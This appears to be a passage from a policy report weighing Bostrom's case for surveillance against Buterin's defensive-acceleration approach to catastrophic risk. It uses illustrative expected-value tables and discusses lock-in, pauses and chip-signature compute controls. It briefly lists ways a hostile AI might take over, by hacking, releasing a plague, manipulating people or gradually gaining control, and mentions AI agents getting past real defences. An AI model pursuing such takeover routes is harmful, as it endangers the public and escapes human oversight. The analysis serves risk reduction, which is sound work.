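Defence is less reliable against other threats. Buterin lists three ways a hostile AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. If defences independently had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of stopping all three would be 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, leaving the attacker a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Bostrom doubts that any protective technology could make nuclear explosions tolerable. Better software and cleaner air also wouldn't stop AI systems from gradually gaining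 control through legal means, such as running companies that people come to depend on.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there may not be time to rebuild the world's software and ventilation. Societies have often improved their defences after a disaster, but they can do this only if they survive it.

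The LessWrong post *reply to vitalik on d acc* argues that d/acc can last only if people keep building only technologies that meet its standards, and keep admiring others who do the same, perhaps for centuries. Religions and markets have lasted that long, but incentives shape culture, and attack tools may still be profitable in 2200. Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked equipment legally liable for the harm done with it would help by giving them a financial reason to invest in security, whether or not they believe in d/acc.

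### Putting protection first

Differential technology development means deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's 2002 version is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. This can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, since a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the virus than after it.

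In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) compare the approach with promoting low-emission technology to limit climate change. They would support substitutes that do the same job as a dangerous product with less risk, as well as technologies that defend people or make the product itself safer. This requires a government to predict a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

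The idea of spreading protection to prevent war is much older. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught cities under attack how to defend themselves so that aggression would become impractical. The Mohists wanted a peaceful but authoritarian order, which suggests that better defences don't by themselves make a society free.

The length of the gap between attack and protection matters a great deal. Suppose an attack becomes possible five years before a good defence against it, and that each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is

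1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

If governments delayed the attack technology by two years and brought the defence forward by two, the gap would shrink to one year and the risk to 2 per cent. If no defence ever arrived, the risk would reach 64 per cent after 50 years. Bostrom therefore thinks that changing the order of inventions can't solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage even with the best possible technology.

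Some technologies are also hard to classify as protective or dangerous. DNA synthesis helps people make both vaccines and viruses, and a defence may depend on the same discovery as the attack. Bostrom counts tools for detecting secret weapons programmes as mainly protective, so much of AI verification would be worth speeding up. But a tool that finds hidden data centres could also help a government monitor its citizens' computers, or help a rival choose targets.

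### Whether AI favours attackers

Recent events support both optimists and pessimists. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can already get past some real defences, but outside testers have helped OpenAI find and fix flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

Skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends partly on who acts first. Suppose both discover a flaw on the same day. Attackers need three days to exploit it, and owners take 30 days to install the repair, which leaves 27 days of danger. If AI makes both sides three times as fast, the danger lasts nine days. But if AI speeds up only the attackers, because people still have to approve and install each repair, it lasts 29 days.

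Buterin expects defenders to gain from better testing and isolation of software, and from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. He wrote this in January 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence that defenders aren't ready now but doesn't refute his claim about what they could build. Once someone has written a software patch, owners can copy it to millions of machines.

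None of this evidence settles the balance in biology, where nobody can install a repair overnight, or in war, where secure software can't prevent the kind of damage Iran's strikes did to Amazon data centres. The future might therefore favour defence in computing and surveillance in biology, even within the same country.

### A simple model of the choice

A rough calculation can show how the comparison depends on the chance of lock-in. The model is this report's own, not Bostrom's or Buterin's, and all its numbers are illustrative.

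Let V be the value of a good future and L the value of a repressive lock-in, with catastrophe valued at zero. The chance of catastrophe is pD if the world relies on defence and pS if it relies on surveillance. Surveillance also leads to lock-in with probability q. The expected values are

Defence: (1 − pD)V

Surveillance: (1 − pS)[(1 − q)V + qL]

If V is greater than L, surveillance is better only when q is below

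(pD − pS)V / [(1 − pS)(V − L)]

With V set at 1, this gives:

| Risk under defence, pD | Risk under surveillance, pS | Value of lock-in, L | Surveillance is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.2 | About 10% |
| 30% | 2% | 0.2 | About 36% |
| 10% | 2% | −0.5 | About 5% |

In the first row, surveillance prevents four-fifths of the catastrophes, but a one in ten chance of lock-in is enough to cancel the benefit. In the second row, defence is much weaker, so a far larger chance of lock-in is worth accepting. The negative value in the last row means permanent repression would be worse than the catastrophe. Two people who agree about every probability could therefore still disagree about the policy if only one of them thinks life under a permanent dictatorship is worth something.

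### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that surveillance costs nothing unless it leads to lock-in. It also treats every catastrophe as a total loss, although civilisation might recover from the devastation in Bostrom's definition. This table shows what happens when one assumption in the first case changes:

| Change to the first case | Surveillance is better if q is below |
|---|---|
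| Surveillance misses more attacks, so pS is 6% | About 5% |
| Lost privacy and free thought cost 5% of V, even without lock-in | About 4% |
| Civilisation partly recovers, so a catastrophe is worth 0.5 | About 5% |
| Relying on defence has a 6% chance of lock-in | About 16% |

If everyday life under surveillance were more than about 8 per cent worse, surveillance would be the worse option even with no chance of lock-in. Defence has costs too, such as air filters and secure software, but many of these would be worth paying for other reasons. Clean air, for example, also reduces ordinary illness.

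Lock-in can happen under defence even if nobody plans a surveillance state, because an attack that doesn't destroy civilisation may still frighten the public into accepting emergency surveillance. The last row uses an assumed 20 per cent chance that such an attack leads to emergency surveillance and a 30 per cent chance that the surveillance becomes permanent. Multiplying these gives 6 per cent. This calculation puts numbers on Bostrom's argument about timing, and it also reflects Buterin's fear that someone could exploit a dangerous world to become its permanent protector.

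### Risks that rise together

Whatever makes defence fail may make surveillance fail as well. If a single person could make a deadly virus in a kitchen, filters would have trouble stopping it and police would have trouble finding the kitchen. Suppose there is an even chance that protection will turn out to be easy or hard, and that q is 10 per cent and L is 0.2 in both cases:

| | Protection is easy | Protection is hard |
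|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk under defence | 2% | 38% |
| Catastrophe risk under surveillance | 1% | 15% |
| Value of relying on defence | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Value of relying on surveillance | 0.91 | 0.78 |

A government that had to choose now would do better with surveillance, which is worth 0.85 on average, than with defence, which is worth 0.80. If it could first find out how hard protection is, it would choose defence in the easy case and surveillance in the hard one, and the average would rise to 0.88. Research into the balance between attack and defence is therefore worth doing before anyone builds a surveillance system that may be impossible to dismantle. Bostrom would reply that by the time the research is finished, it might be too late to build the system.

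The chance of lock-in and the chance of catastrophe may also be linked, but the formula gives a surveillance society the same pS whether or not its government is repressive. A repressive government could silence scientists who warn that its own laboratories are unsafe, which might make catastrophe more likely than the formula assumes. It might instead prevent attacks very effectively because it tolerates no secrets.

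### Doing some of both

Buterin himself would accept some central control in an emergency. If liability rules weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received a weekly signature from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one army's chips running while shutting down the rest.

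In the earlier example, protection arrived five years after the attack technology. If a pause delayed the attack technology by two years while work on protection continued, the gap would fall to three years and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 10 to 6 per cent. With L at 0.2, the pause would be worth having as long as it raised the chance of lock-in by less than about 5 percentage points. The pause couldn't last indefinitely, because the compute needed would keep falling and gradually cancel the cut.

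Buterin's design also has weaknesses. Any of the three bodies could stop most of the world's large AI systems by withholding its signature, which would give it great bargaining power. The safeguard against governments extending the scheme to consumer devices is also weak. Buterin hopes the nuisance of going online every week would discourage them, but most laptops and phones are already online every day.

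The risk from ordinary monitoring also grows over time. If surveillance carries a 0.2 per cent chance of lock-in each year, the total chance is about 2 per cent after ten years and passes 10 per cent after 53. A temporary system is therefore much safer than a permanent one, provided that it does end. A treaty could make inspections expire unless all the parties renew them. It could also limit inspectors to large data centres, so that inspecting anyone's laptop would require a new agreement.

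Although their larger visions differ, Bostrom and Buterin agree on some first steps, including air filtration and early detection of disease outbreaks. Testing a city's wastewater for viruses, for example, monitors a whole population but needn't identify anyone. Bostrom also recommends closer checks on staff in some biology laboratories and on buyers of sensitive supplies, which would affect thousands of people instead of billions. If dangerous models become able to run on laptops, monitoring large data centres will be less useful, but governments that have taken these steps will have less reason to start monitoring laptops.
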